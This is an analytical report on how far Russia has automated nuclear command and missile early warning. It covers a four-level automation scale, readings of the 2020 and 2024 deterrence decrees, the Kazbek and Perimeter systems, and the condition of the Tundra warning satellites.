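# Automation in Russian and Chinese nuclear command and early warning

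## What can be automated in nuclear command and early warning

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, procedures, computers and communications through which a country's leaders learn of an attack, decide what to do, and order or forbid the use of nuclear weapons. Early warning is the part that detects missiles in flight, using satellites that pick up the heat of rocket engines and radars that track the missiles. The weapons must always work when the leader orders their use and never work without that order, and these two requirements are in tension.

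Machines have done some of the work of nuclear command and early warning from the start, mainly because warning times are so short. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study of the American system, says that an intercontinental missile may leave 15 to 30 minutes between warning and impact, and a missile from a nearby submarine only a few. In the 1950s the United States built an air defence network whose large computers turned radar data into tracks of aircraft. By the 1970s American satellites were automatically detecting missile plumes against the background.

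That was automation by fixed rules. An engineer described what a missile looks like to the sensor (how bright it is, for how long, and how fast it moves), and the computer checked each signal against that description. In machine learning, which is most of what people now mean by artificial intelligence, the engineer instead supplies recorded examples, and the program adjusts itself until it sorts them correctly. A learned model may handle cases that nobody thought to write a rule for, but its failures are harder to foresee and trace. There are also no recordings of a mass nuclear attack to train it on, because none has ever happened.

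### From detection to launch

The American chain is the most useful example because it is the best documented. Russia and China arrange some steps differently and publish far less about them.

When a missile leaves its silo, an infrared satellite detects the plume along with noise. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) reports that a 2011 instruction of US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, lists aurora and solar glare among the sources of noise. Fixed rules can compare the signal with stored signatures, and a learned model might separate plumes from glare more reliably. A person then releases the report. In the network that warns American forces overseas, the operator must act twice in peacetime before a report goes out, for instance by entering the release command a second time. In a crisis, the site commander is allowed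 to waive the second action.

Radars detect a missile as it rises into view and measure its position repeatedly, and a computer calculates where it will land. Rule-based software handles this well because the calculation is physics, and a person can add almost nothing. Machine learning is more useful for telling warheads from decoys and debris. Hays notes that the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI algorithms for sorting trajectories in cluttered conditions.

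The next step is to assess whether the event is an attack, a test or a space launch. Software matches satellite reports with radar tracks, and machine-learning models could combine more kinds of data faster. But people do much of the work, a surprising amount of it by voice. Staff at regional warning posts read out reports in a set format, and a central warning centre polls the posts and summarises their reports. The commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, judges whether North America is under attack. The instruction calls some officers "walkers", and Hayes suspects that they go from console to console to reconcile what the screens show.

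Alerting leaders is more mechanical. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer based on open sources, describes software that classifies and escalates alerts using preset thresholds, such as a large heat signature or a ballistic path. A learned model could prioritize alerts by weighing many signs at once. After an alert, people join a series of conference calls, each bringing in more senior officials, until the president is on the line.

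The president makes the decision, proving his identity with codes on a card and choosing among prepared strike options. Software can already display those options and their consequences. Machine learning might also simulate how the adversary would react to each option, something like a wargame run in nearly real time.

Once the president has chosen, pre-programmed software composes the coded order, and the Pentagon's command centre sends it over several radio and satellite routes at once. AI could detect jamming and reroute the message faster than an operator. Missile crews then check the order against sealed codes, and two people must act together to carry it out. Most American weapons also have electronic locks that need a code. A machine following fixed rules could do nearly all of this last step, but the United States deliberately keeps people involved. Hays notes that the designers meant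 the locks to slow the process down.

### Launch on warning

The pressure on the people involved depends on when a state plans to fire. Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the first warhead explodes. According to the disarmament group Global Zero (2020), it requires early detection, a quick decision by the leader and rapid launch by the crews. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. Hays uses "launch under attack" to mean a launch after the first detonations, while other American writers use it to mean a launch before them.

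A country that waits for nuclear explosions before retaliating does not have to trust sensors to confirm an attack, but it may lose its silo-based missiles, command posts and leaders. Declassified papers collected by the National Security Archive (2019) show that American officials argued for decades over whether to launch before incoming missiles hit. A 1975 RAND report in the collection estimated that Minuteman missiles could reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision, so launching in time was feasible. A critique from the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide in a few minutes but objected that he should not have to. Carter's Defense Department, however, backed the option because it would strengthen deterrence. Under Reagan, official policy was to leave Soviet planners unsure whether the United States would launch before impact, without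 relying irrevocably on doing so.

Winnefeld (2019), a retired American admiral, thinks the time pressure creates unacceptable risks that the president will fail to respond to a real attack or will respond to a false alarm. He argues for an option to respond later. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) is somewhat less worried about isolated errors, arguing that no sensible head of state would launch over a report of one or a few missiles. It adds that Russia and the United States both still plan for launch on warning against a massive attack, and that the danger of a fatal mistake is greatest in a crisis.

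Whether a state plans to launch before or after an incoming strike lands also affects what it is tempted to automate. A state that plans to launch before impact wants faster sensing and assessment, while one that expects to retaliate afterward worries more about getting a launch order through a damaged command system. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) gives the second concern as the reason for automated systems such as Perimeter, the Soviet-built "Dead Hand".

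### False alarms and missed attacks

A warning system can report an attack that is not happening (a false alarm) or fail to report one that is (a missed attack). If engineers set a given sensor's threshold low enough for a faint plume to trigger a report, sunlight and harmless launches will also trigger more reports. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases the chance of missing a real missile. The Strategic Command instruction describes this balance as adjustable but states that the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated".

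The same instruction balances speed against false reports differently for different users. Regional commanders accept more false reports in return for faster warning because short-range missiles arrive so quickly. Warning of an attack on the homeland has to be "unambiguous". Hayes thinks the frequent use of this word may mislead, because real information in a crisis is usually ambiguous.

Better technology can reduce false alarms and missed attacks at the same time, which moving the threshold cannot do. A sharper sensor or a better classifier distinguishes missiles from noise more accurately at any threshold. This is the serious case for AI in early warning, which *Out of the Loop Again* raises only as a possibility.

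Another remedy is dual phenomenology, the rule that two physically different kinds of sensor, normally infrared satellites and radars, must each confirm an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a satellite system examines 10,000 harmless events a year and mistakes one in a thousand for an attack, giving ten false alarms a year. If a radar with the same error rate must agree, and the two err independently, both will be wrong about the same event one time in a million, or about once in a century. The rule also makes real attacks harder to confirm. If each sensor detects 99% of them, both will detect only about 98%, so the share of attacks without full confirmation doubles from 1% to about 2%. Confirmation also takes longer, because the radar can't detect a missile until it comes into view.

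That calculation assumes that the two sensors err independently. Sunlight reflected off clouds may cause a false alarm on an infrared satellite but does not affect radar. However, a fault in software that processes both data streams can corrupt both at once, in which case the second confirmation adds very little evidence of an attack.

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate or verdict. This reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps the system working if one fails. But *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026), an article on China, explains that a single verdict can hide whether the satellite and the radar each detected an attack or whether a strong signal from one made up for a weak signal from the other. With minutes left, operators may accept a confident verdict without checking what produced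 it. Fusion is compatible with dual phenomenology, which requires two different types of sensor to confirm an attack, only if someone can still see each sensor's result.

Accounts differ even on the American rule. Saltini and colleagues write that an alert needs detections from two independent sensor systems, while Hays thinks the infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the president. Both may be right if one system is enough to wake leaders but two are needed before anyone treats the attack as real.

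People are a further check on warning systems. In the best-known case, in 1983, the Soviet system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the key officer on duty, judged the report a computer error and did not pass the warning up the chain of command.

### Four levels of automation

Much writing on this subject is confused because "automated" can mean anything from a heat sensor to a doomsday machine. A four-level scale distinguishes these cases.

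| Level | What the machine does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The machine senses | Detects and tracks missiles | Judge what the detections mean |
| 2. The machine advises | Combines reports, rates the threat, alerts leaders, proposes options | Decide whether to believe it, and what to do |
| 3. The machine transmits a human order | Encodes and relays the order, in some designs right to the launcher | Give the order |
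| 4. The machine decides | Starts a launch on its own reading of events | Nothing at that moment, though someone may have switched it on beforehand |

The levels describe functions, so one country can have systems at several levels at once. A system at any level may use fixed rules or machine learning. A crude device with a few seismic sensors and a timer could be at level 4 without any AI, so evidence of automation is not evidence of AI. A very advanced neural network could be at level 1 if it only cleaned up satellite images, so evidence of AI does not show that a machine has any control over launch.

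Russia automates its nuclear command at levels 1 and 2, if the account in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin 2019) is correct. Ryabikhin, a Russian researcher and former Soviet air force officer, writes that the designers of the warning system wanted "maximum automation" in generating its messages. They first planned to give an operator a visual channel for judging the satellite picture, but later removed it because they thought well-tested algorithms would perform better than a less-trained officer under stress. The system now sends threat levels up the chain of command automatically. An officer with Petrov's doubts can argue for blocking the warning, but the system sends it without his approval.

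The same is true at level 3. A computer system called Kazbek carries the leaders' permission to the missile forces. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a portable terminal for it, the Cheget or "nuclear briefcase". Permission requires codes from at least two of the three. Ryabikhin adds that a newer version can send orders directly to launchers.

At level 4, the claim is false for this ordinary chain because Kazbek has nothing to send until people enter their codes. Perimeter is the disputed exception. Ryabikhin's account comes from one man and has few references. It is also not perfectly consistent, since he insists that the warning process is impossible without human involvement. But it is enough to show that a single yes or no about Russian automation would be wrong.

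The boundaries between levels also need watching. Sethi's *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* recommends an air gap, meaning no direct connection, between early warning and launch commands. If the output of a level 2 system feeds directly into a level 3 system, the result is level 4, even if nobody set out to build a machine that decides. Time pressure can have a similar effect without a direct connection. A leader with three minutes and a single confident assessment on the screen is formally at level 2, but how much he is deciding is open to doubt.

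According to SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, just over half of the nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they will keep human control over nuclear use. Such statements rule out level 4 but not the other three levels, where most of the automation is. The question for Russia and China is therefore which of the four levels each state's systems fall into, and how strong the evidence is.

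## Reading Russian doctrine and official statements on automated command

Russia's main public text on when it might use nuclear weapons is a short presidential decree on nuclear deterrence, the prevention of an attack by threatening retaliation. President Vladimir Putin approved one edition in June 2020 and its replacement on 19 November 2024. The 2024 edition is available in English as the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020) is an informal translation of the 2020 edition by CNA, an American research organisation. Other writers call the decree the "Basic Principles".

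The decree binds every Russian government body involved in nuclear deterrence, which gives it more weight than a speech or a press release. It is also a message to adversaries. One principle of deterrence in both editions is to keep an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of any nuclear use. Vague wording may therefore be deliberate, and a missing detail is weak evidence about how the forces work. As Ryabikhin points out, none of the nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty publishes its operational plans.

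### What the decree permits

| Subject | June 2020 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | "Reliable information" on the launch of missiles attacking Russia or its allies | The same condition, translated as "reliable data" |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Their use on the territory of Russia or its allies | Adds their use against Russian forces and facilities abroad |
| Critical infrastructure | Hostile actions against state or military sites whose loss could disrupt nuclear retaliation | Nearly the same |
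| Conventional attack | Aggression that puts "the very existence of the state" in jeopardy | Aggression against Russia or Belarus that creates a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity |
| Air and space attack | No separate condition | Reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic vehicles that then cross the Russian border |
| Who decides | The president | The president |

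In the ministry's translation, these conditions "enable the possibility" of nuclear use but do not require it. The ballistic missile condition therefore permits launch on warning, but a president could wait for the first explosions without violating the policy.

Much depends on the word "reliable", which neither edition defines. It might mean that both satellites and radars have detected the attack, but the decree does not require this. The decree also sets no minimum number of missiles. It does not require the missiles to be nuclear, which is understandable because warning sensors cannot detect what a warhead contains. Nor does it specify whether a person or a program judges the data to be reliable. If Ryabikhin is right that the warning system generates its messages and threat levels automatically, software does much of the judging before anything reaches the president.

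The condition on critical infrastructure would seem to cover warning radars and command posts, and its wording does not limit hostile actions to physical attack. Ryabikhin reports that military experts have discussed using nuclear weapons to deter a massive cyberattack on command and warning networks. He sees many reasons against a nuclear response, including the difficulty of proving who was responsible. Still, the more Russia relies on computers to warn of attack and transmit orders, the more kinds of interference could fall under this condition.

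The Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* highlights the change on conventional attack, where a "critical threat" has replaced a threat to the state's existence. The new condition on air and space attack, which requires both a massive launch and a border crossing, matters more for automation. Russia built its missile attack warning system to detect ballistic missiles. Cruise missiles and drones may fly low and change course, and many types can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. Assessing whether the condition has been met would therefore also require air-defence data and involve more guesswork.

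A computer could apply this condition only if someone had first defined its terms. "Massive" has no numerical threshold, and the border is disputed. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, an annual estimate by the Federation of American Scientists, ask whether Russia's "territories" include the parts of Ukraine that it has annexed. Ukraine has sent large waves of drones into Russia during the war without a nuclear response, which fits the reading that the conditions permit nuclear use without requiring it.

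*Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy* (Liang and Mutalov, 2024) traces the revision to a yearlong analysis by a group from several ministries. Putin previewed the group's recommendations on 25 September 2024. But Kristensen and colleagues consider it unclear whether the military has changed its plans to match.

### The president's decision and the missing machines

In both editions, a one-sentence paragraph gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 edition adds a principle of centralised command over nuclear use, including of weapons outside Russia. The last part presumably refers to Belarus, where Kristensen and colleagues think a storage site for Russian warheads is nearly complete.

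Neither the 2020 edition nor the 2024 edition mentions automated command, algorithms or artificial intelligence, and neither names Kazbek or Perimeter. The nearest references are to other countries' technology. Both editions list an adversary's unmanned combat vehicles among the dangers to Russia, and the 2024 edition adds anti-satellite weapons. The 2020 edition mentions missile warning systems only as something an adversary might deploy on another state's territory.

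The decree's sentence on the president rules out a machine that decides on its own authority. But it does not require him to decide after a warning arrives, and the decree does not cover delegation or what happens if he is dead. A president who authorised a launch in advance, to go ahead if certain conditions were met, could claim to have made the decision himself. The sentence is therefore compatible with everything at levels 1 to 3, and arguably with a system that someone switches on beforehand.

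Accounts of the equipment also differ on whether a launch requires the president. Kristensen and colleagues write that the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff must co-sign an order from Putin. In Ryabikhin's version, codes from any two of the three briefcases are enough, which, taken literally, would allow the two officials to act without the president. *Strategic Command and Control*, an old Federation of American Scientists page, goes further, stating that the General Staff has direct access to the launch codes and could start a missile attack without political permission. These accounts may be less contradictory than they look, because the decree concerns who has the right to order a launch, while the old page concerns who is physically able to carry one out. The page is too dated to establish who has that ability now.

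### The retaliatory-meeting strike

Russian officers use the term retaliatory-meeting strike (*otvetno-vstrechny udar*) for a strike launched while the enemy's missiles are still in flight. It is close to what Americans call launch on warning. The Kremlin's translators translate it as "reciprocal counter strike", and news agencies often shorten it to "retaliatory strike", which does not distinguish it from a strike launched after the enemy's warheads have landed.

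Putin gave his fullest explanation on 18 October 2018 at the Valdai Club, an annual conference with foreign experts on Russia. According to the Kremlin's *Meeting of the Valdai International Discussion Club* (2018), he said that Russia would use nuclear weapons only when it knew "for certain" that an aggressor was attacking its territory. He said the warning system detects the launch of a strategic missile, identifies the area it came from, tracks its flight, and works out where the warhead will fall. He added that it "takes a few seconds" to know for certain that Russia is under attack.

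A few seconds is a plausible time for software to classify a track but far too short for a leader to question the result, so the remark, taken literally, suggests that certainty comes from the machine. But Putin was answering a moderator's question about his earlier comment on whether the world was worth having without Russia in it, not explaining a procedure. In the same answer, he said that Russians would go to paradise as martyrs while their attackers would simply perish. His description of the warning system is consistent with what Ryabikhin and others report, but his statements about the few seconds and martyrdom are better read as a warning to adversaries.

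Putin also said at Valdai that Russia's doctrine had no provision for a pre-emptive strike and that Russia could not be the one to start a nuclear catastrophe. He left out that the military doctrine of 2014, then in force, also allowed nuclear use in response to a conventional attack that threatened the state's existence. The War Zone's *Putin Reveals Existence Of New Nuclear Command Bunker* reports that two years later, on 10 November 2020, Putin indicated that he would authorise a nuclear strike only in response to one against Russia. The decree he had approved five months earlier allowed nuclear use in more circumstances. The decree is a better guide to Russian policy than remarks that conflict with it.

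When asked on 7 December 2022 whether Russia could renounce striking first, he replied, according to The Independent, that a country that never strikes first would not strike second either, because an attack would sharply limit its ability to respond. Two days later, at a press conference in Kyrgyzstan, he again described the retaliatory-meeting strike. In Ukrainska Pravda's version (2022), the warning system "records the fact that they were launched, and then, the response will follow".

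That sentence mentions no person, so it could be read as describing an automatic launch. But in The Independent's version of the same remarks, Putin says that "we launch" after the warning system receives a signal. He most likely left out the decision because he wanted the response to sound inevitable. Neither version amends the decree.

Press coverage can also misstate Russian doctrine. Ryabikhin writes that Russia dropped the Soviet pledge of no first use in 1993. UPI (2022), working from the Kremlin's transcript, nevertheless reported that Russia might abandon a doctrine that prevented it from using nuclear weapons first, when it had no such doctrine.

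Putin's statements establish that Russia wants to be able to launch before impact and wants others to know it. They do not show how officers check a warning or how often the leadership would choose to act on one. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a study of Russian command arrangements, assumes that a serious international crisis, perhaps with conventional fighting already under way, would precede almost any decision to use these forces. If so, the president would probably judge a warning in light of that crisis.

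### What officials mean by "automated"

On 11 November 2020 Putin met defence officials in Sochi to discuss nuclear command and, unusually, the Kremlin released a transcript. Interfax's *Putin praises high level of control elements of Russia's strategic nuclear forces* quotes him as saying that engineers had modernised the fixed and mobile command posts and improved their resistance to interference. He said the posts could now receive comprehensive information in real time, assess the situation and make "substantiated decisions", and that a new, exceptionally well protected command facility was almost complete.

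Most of this is level 2 on the four-level scale, since the phrase about command posts making decisions most naturally refers to the officers inside them. Putin did not mention AI. He compared the equipment to a Kalashnikov rifle for its simplicity and reliability. The War Zone quotes him as saying that the systems remain that simple and reliable, while in Interfax's version he says it is important to make sure that they do. A preference for simple equipment would be only weak evidence against the use of complicated learned models, since the comparison doesn't show what software the command posts run.

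The word "automated" appears mostly in connection with the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based missiles. Their automated combat control system (ASBU in Russian) carries orders to the launchers. Russian has separate words for "automated" (*avtomatizirovanny*), which normally implies people working with machines, and "automatic" (*avtomatichesky*), which implies a machine working alone. Ryabikhin explains the first as "computer aided". English headlines often confuse the two.

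The system's main work begins after someone has decided to launch. It uses several communication channels so that the order can get through even if an attack has destroyed part of the network. The receiving equipment uses codes to check that the order is genuine. The system then reports back that the order arrived and what condition the missile is in. Nikolai Solovtsov, a former commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, described sending launch orders, receiving reports and monitoring each missile as the system's traditional functions. He said that the version his forces were then completing could also change targets and attack options.

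This is level 3 automation, and fixed rules suit it better than machine learning. An order must arrive exactly as the sender wrote it, so the program should not interpret it. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* claims that the command structure precludes accidental transmission of a launch order or delivery of an unauthorised one. That is a strong claim to make about any real machine, but it indicates what the designers were trying to achieve. Many people also remain in the network. Ryabikhin writes that the central command post, in a bunker 30 metres underground near Moscow, is in constant contact with posts where almost 6,000 officers are on duty.

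### Digital generations

Officials number the versions of this system by generation. Solovtsov called the version of about 2008 the third. In 2011 the Polish magazine Altair described a fourth, which could assign new targets in real time and had at least three copies of its communication and data-processing equipment. Altair called only one function fully automatic, the search for faulty components. DefenceTalk reported that Sergei Karakayev, by then commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, also stressed the triple communication links in an interview with *Izvestia*.

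The fourth generation of the combat management system arrived with Yars, a mobile intercontinental missile. According to TASS, the Defence Ministry said the system would let launchers on patrol move any distance. Interfax's *RVSN introduces fourth generation combat management system* (2015) quotes a ministry spokesman as saying that it made orders more likely to get through, and over longer ranges. This is a real improvement for a mobile missile force, but it does not involve a machine making choices.

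The ministry planned to introduce a fifth-generation command system from 2016. SatNews' *Russia—New Command System To Be In Place By 2016* (2013) relays the ministry's description of a system that sends digital orders straight to the launch pad, bypassing intermediate levels, and allows prompt retargeting. In March 2016, according to Interfax's *RVSN to begin switching to automated combat control system in 2016* (2016), industry was still testing the system, and the ministry expected to begin fitting elements of it to modernised command centres and to missiles under development.

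The generation numbers are a poor measure of progress, because officials or reporters credited each of the third, fourth and fifth generations with sending orders directly to launchers. Solovtsov was talking about silos, so later versions may have extended the link to mobile missiles or made it more dependable. Press officers may also have announced the same feature more than once. Either way, each generation looks more like a moderate upgrade than a new kind of system.

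Later statements are less specific. TASS's *Russian Strategic Missile Forces fully ready to perform missions* quotes Karakayev, apparently in December 2023, as saying that the control system "consistently demonstrates its reliability". The quote doesn't specify the generation of equipment or how many units have it. The plan for 2016 doesn't establish what was installed, because Russian schedules for nuclear equipment slip badly. Kristensen and colleagues note that the Sarmat missile, planned for introduction in 2018, was still in flight testing in May 2026. They also write that silo and submarine missiles remain ready to launch within minutes, so an assessor in 2026 can be fairly confident that orders travel fast but much less confident about which generation of equipment carries them.

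The direct link is the most important claim in these announcements. It saves time and keeps the network working if intermediate posts are gone. It also bypasses officers who might have questioned a strange order. The launch still depends on a human order at the top, but fewer people can stop it on the way down. The announcements leave unclear whether a crew at the launcher must still act once the order arrives.

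### Where the Defence Ministry's AI policy fits

A digital system for sending orders doesn't have to contain any AI. In 2022 the Defence Ministry set up a department to develop military AI, which is evidence of general interest across the armed forces. To show that nuclear command uses AI, a source would have to name a nuclear system and the task the software performs in it.

Broader writing on Russian military AI seldom deals with nuclear command directly. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a long-running effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons in a single digital loop. The concept covers forces and weapons in general, but if Russia built its nuclear command that way, the boundary between warning and launch would need close attention. In *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army*, Luzin identifies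 the 27th Central Research Institute as the defence ministry's main centre for AI work. He expects AI to be used in aircraft, artillery, simulated campaigns and supply, but does not discuss nuclear forces.

Luzin is sceptical about how much the institute can do. He found it advertising for a researcher in applied mathematics and automated control at roughly $400 to $540 a month. He also lists incompatible systems, shortages of Russian-made electronics, and paperwork that slows the handling of classified information. Nuclear command may get better people and more money than the rest of the army, so these weaknesses may not apply to it to the same degree.

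He also worries that officers may follow a system's recommendations as a formality so that responsibility falls on the machine, a risk he says Russian military theorists recognise. This risk would exist at any level of funding. If officers deferred to the system in this way, an official could still truthfully say that a person had made the decision.

### Perimeter as description and as threat

The claim that Russia already has AI in nuclear command usually concerns Perimeter. In Ryabikhin's account, the system monitors the situation with its own sensors and launches command missiles if the normal chain of command no longer works. These missiles broadcast launch orders in flight to the surviving missiles in silos and submarines, even if the crews at the missile units are dead. He mentions a report that the system's central software is based on artificial intelligence, but he calls it unconfirmed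 and says most of what people know about Perimeter comes from rumour.

Perimeter's age makes the AI claim less significant. The system first operated in 1984, according to The War Zone, and entered service in 1986, according to Ryabikhin, who cites the Defence Ministry's website. Military software of that period would have followed rules written by engineers, even if it was called artificial intelligence. Russia may have replaced the software since, but an unconfirmed report about the system's core is not evidence that it did.

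In a rival account, a human crew starts the launch. The War Zone, citing David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a book on Perimeter, describes duty officers in a deep bunker watching three lights. One would show that the leadership had delegated its authority in advance, another that an attack had killed the leaders, and the third that a nuclear strike had taken place. If all three were lit, the officers would begin the launch. The Soviet Union reportedly considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. If Hoffman is right, Perimeter is at level 3, because the leadership gives permission beforehand and a human crew carries out the final step. It is at level 4 if the sensors can start the command missiles without that crew.

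Commanders have confirmed the system's existence without settling this point. According to Ryabikhin, Karakayev told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told the weekly *Zvezda* in 2018 that it was working and that Russia had even improved it, but he did not say how. He conceded that Russia would have few missiles left to launch by the time the system came into use.

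These statements are good evidence that Perimeter exists. Both men were in a position to know, and outside researchers had been describing the system since 1993. The statements are weaker evidence that it works well, because a commander would want adversaries to believe that retaliation is certain whatever condition the equipment is in. Yesin's concession is more informative because it could weaken that belief. It also agrees with Putin's answer of 7 December 2022, because if waiting for an attack would sharply limit Russia's response, Perimeter is at best a partial substitute for launching early.

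Dmitry Medvedev's 2025 remark about the "Dead Hand" was far less formal than published doctrine. Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, was trading insults online with President Donald Trump. On 31 July he wrote on Telegram that Trump should remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be, though he also said it does not exist in nature. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move to "appropriate regions". He did not make clear whether they were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered.

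Medvedev would have had a nuclear briefcase as president and probably knows a good deal about Perimeter, but his post has no technical content and, taken literally, contradicts Karakayev. The post is evidence of how Russian officials use the system's reputation, and Trump's answer is evidence that the reputation has some effect. Neither statement is a reason to change an estimate of how much of Perimeter is automatic.

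## Tracing Russia's missile attack warning system and its automation

The "reliable data" in the 2024 decree and the "few seconds" in Putin's Valdai remark both come from the missile attack warning system, or SPRN (its Russian initials). Its satellites and radars report to a command post near Moscow, which passes the result to the leadership. Ryabikhin dates the first working version to August 1970, when it consisted of the command post and two radars, near Murmansk and Riga. The satellites were added later and are still the weaker part of the system.

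### From Oko to Tundra

The first Soviet warning satellites, Oko ("eye"), watched for missiles rising against the dark background of space. Each satellite had to hold its position carefully to keep this view, and the setting sun could blind it. In *EKS*, a detailed early-2021 study of the replacement satellites, Hendrickx blames this viewing angle for the 1983 false alarm that Petrov overruled. He thinks officers higher up might well have cancelled the alarm anyway, because the radars had detected nothing to confirm it.

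A second generation, introduced in 1991, watched from geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. These satellites could see a missile against the background of the Earth, but many failed early. Russia kept launching both generations into the early 2010s, largely from leftover Soviet hardware. Ryabikhin, citing the newspaper *Kommersant*, counts three satellites at the end of 2014, one faulty and two providing coverage for only a few hours a day. Hendrickx writes that the last ones were retired that year. Pavel Podvig, a Geneva-based expert on Russian nuclear weapons, reported on his website in February 2015 that Russia had lost them all (*Blog archive*). Russia therefore had little or no satellite warning until the first replacement reached orbit in November 2015.

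The replacement is the Integrated Space System (EKS in Russian), also called Kupol, or "dome". All EKS satellites launched so far are of the Tundra type. Russia announced the programme in 1999 and originally planned to launch the first satellite in 2007, but it launched eight years late.

Each Tundra satellite follows an elongated 12-hour orbit, with a low point between about 1,400 and 2,000 kilometres above the Earth and a high point of about 38,000 kilometres over the northern hemisphere. It moves slowly near the high point and stays over the same region for several hours, so a few satellites in succession can watch that region continuously. Each satellite reaches its high point twice a day, once roughly over Greenland and once over Russia's Far East. From the Greenland position, it can apparently detect launches from North America and the Atlantic.

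According to Podvig's status page, *Early warning*, four satellites are enough to cover all potential launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably require ten. With more satellites, losing one does not leave a gap in coverage, and two can watch the same area so their detections can be compared. In 2021 Hendrickx thought the Pacific, where American missile submarines patrol, was not covered because an eastern ground station was unfinished. Podvig lists an eastern centre near Komsomolsk-on-Amur among the centres that receive satellite data, so Russia may have closed this gap. A Russian commander expected the full constellation by 2024. Russia has launched six satellites, the last in November 2022.

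### What Tundra's sensors can do

An anonymous defence industry source told TASS in 2020 that the Tundra satellites had "infrared sensors of a new generation" and could automatically follow a missile and predict where its warheads would land. But Hendrickx, who pieced the design together from contracts, patents and technical papers, found that the main telescope is almost certainly an update of a 1980s design and that it uses vidicons, a kind of television camera tube. The prime contractor, Kometa, said in a 2016 paper that work on such tubes had stopped, partly because they were not sensitive enough and had too few pixels. The tubes may still be adequate, though. A 2001 Russian dissertation argued that cooled tubes outperformed solid-state sensors and coped better with radiation.

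In December 2019, Aleksei Krivoruchko, then a deputy defence minister, said the system had detected 64 ballistic missile launches and 136 space launches. Of these 200 launches, 132 were foreign. If the figures are right, the satellites can detect real rockets, including other countries'. But Krivoruchko did not say how many launches they had missed or how many false alarms they had raised, so the figures don't show how reliable the system is. Single test launches are also much easier to handle than a mass attack.

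Krivoruchko also called EKS "as good as" the American satellite system. In 2021, Hendrickx counted eleven infrared sensors on the newer American satellites, compared with one main telescope on each of Russia's four Tundra satellites. Hendrickx thinks Krivoruchko must have meant the finished constellation, which would include geostationary satellites. Those were far behind schedule because of sanctions on electronics and delays to their launch rocket.

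### How many satellites work in 2026

Outside observers cannot tell whether a satellite's sensor works, but they can track its orbit. The pull of the Moon and Sun and the uneven shape of the Earth slowly shift a Tundra orbit, and operators fire small thrusters to correct it. Podvig looks for these corrections in each satellite's mean motion, the number of times it circles the Earth in a day. If the corrections stop, the satellite may have failed.

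In *Space segment of Russia's early-warning system* (2025), Podvig used this method to count four working satellites in January 2024 and three in March 2025. In December 2025, he wrote in *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system* (2025) that perhaps only one was left. Four days later, he partly withdrew this estimate in *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026).

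| Satellite | Launched | Evidence on its condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-2510 | November 2015 | Clearly out of position |
| Cosmos-2518 | May 2017 | Clearly out of position |
| Cosmos-2541 | September 2019 | Last clear correction in March 2025; still near its old position |
| Cosmos-2546 | May 2020 | Seemed to stop in October or November 2024; still near its old position |
| Cosmos-2552 | November 2021 | Missed or delayed a correction expected in November 2025; still near its old position |
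| Cosmos-2563 | November 2022 | Last clear correction in July 2025; still near its old position |

Two other satellite watchers had changed Podvig's mind. Jonathan McDowell pointed out that the high points of the four newest satellites' orbits had barely moved in longitude, unlike those of the two oldest. Scott Tilley noticed that all four had begun drifting west together around September 2025, which looks more like a planned move than four separate failures. He also picked up radio signals consistent with normal operation. Podvig accepted that Tundra satellites can probably see missiles against the Earth, and so do not need to hold position as exactly as Oko satellites did. But he still thought that the lack of regular corrections was a bad sign and that the satellites' ground tracks did not look healthy.

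McDowell and Tilley have the better argument on whether the satellites are under control, but their evidence is weaker on whether the satellites can give warning, because a satellite whose infrared telescope has failed could still hold its orbit and transmit. Podvig's status page lists the four as possibly operational as of January 2026. He expected their status to become clearer within a few months, but by late August his archive listed no newer post on the satellites. The best estimate for 2026 is therefore up to four working satellites, with low confidence in the number.

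Some press reports presented the losses with more certainty than Podvig did. NV's *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (2025) announced the loss in its headline, and Nasha Niva wrote that Russia had lost two spacecraft almost simultaneously, though it also relayed his caution about a third. Both relied on his December post, so they are not independent evidence. Kristensen and colleagues warn about reports repeating one another's estimates until the estimates seem well supported. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* lists missile warning among the functions of Russia's satellites but does not establish how many can perform it.

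The question will soon become more pressing as the satellites age. Hendrickx gives their design life as at least seven and a half years, which the oldest of the four will reach in early 2027 and the next later that year. Satellites often last longer than their design life, but Russia is launching less than it used to. The Space Force counts 17 Russian launches in 2025, compared with an average of more than 26 a year between 1995 and 2015.

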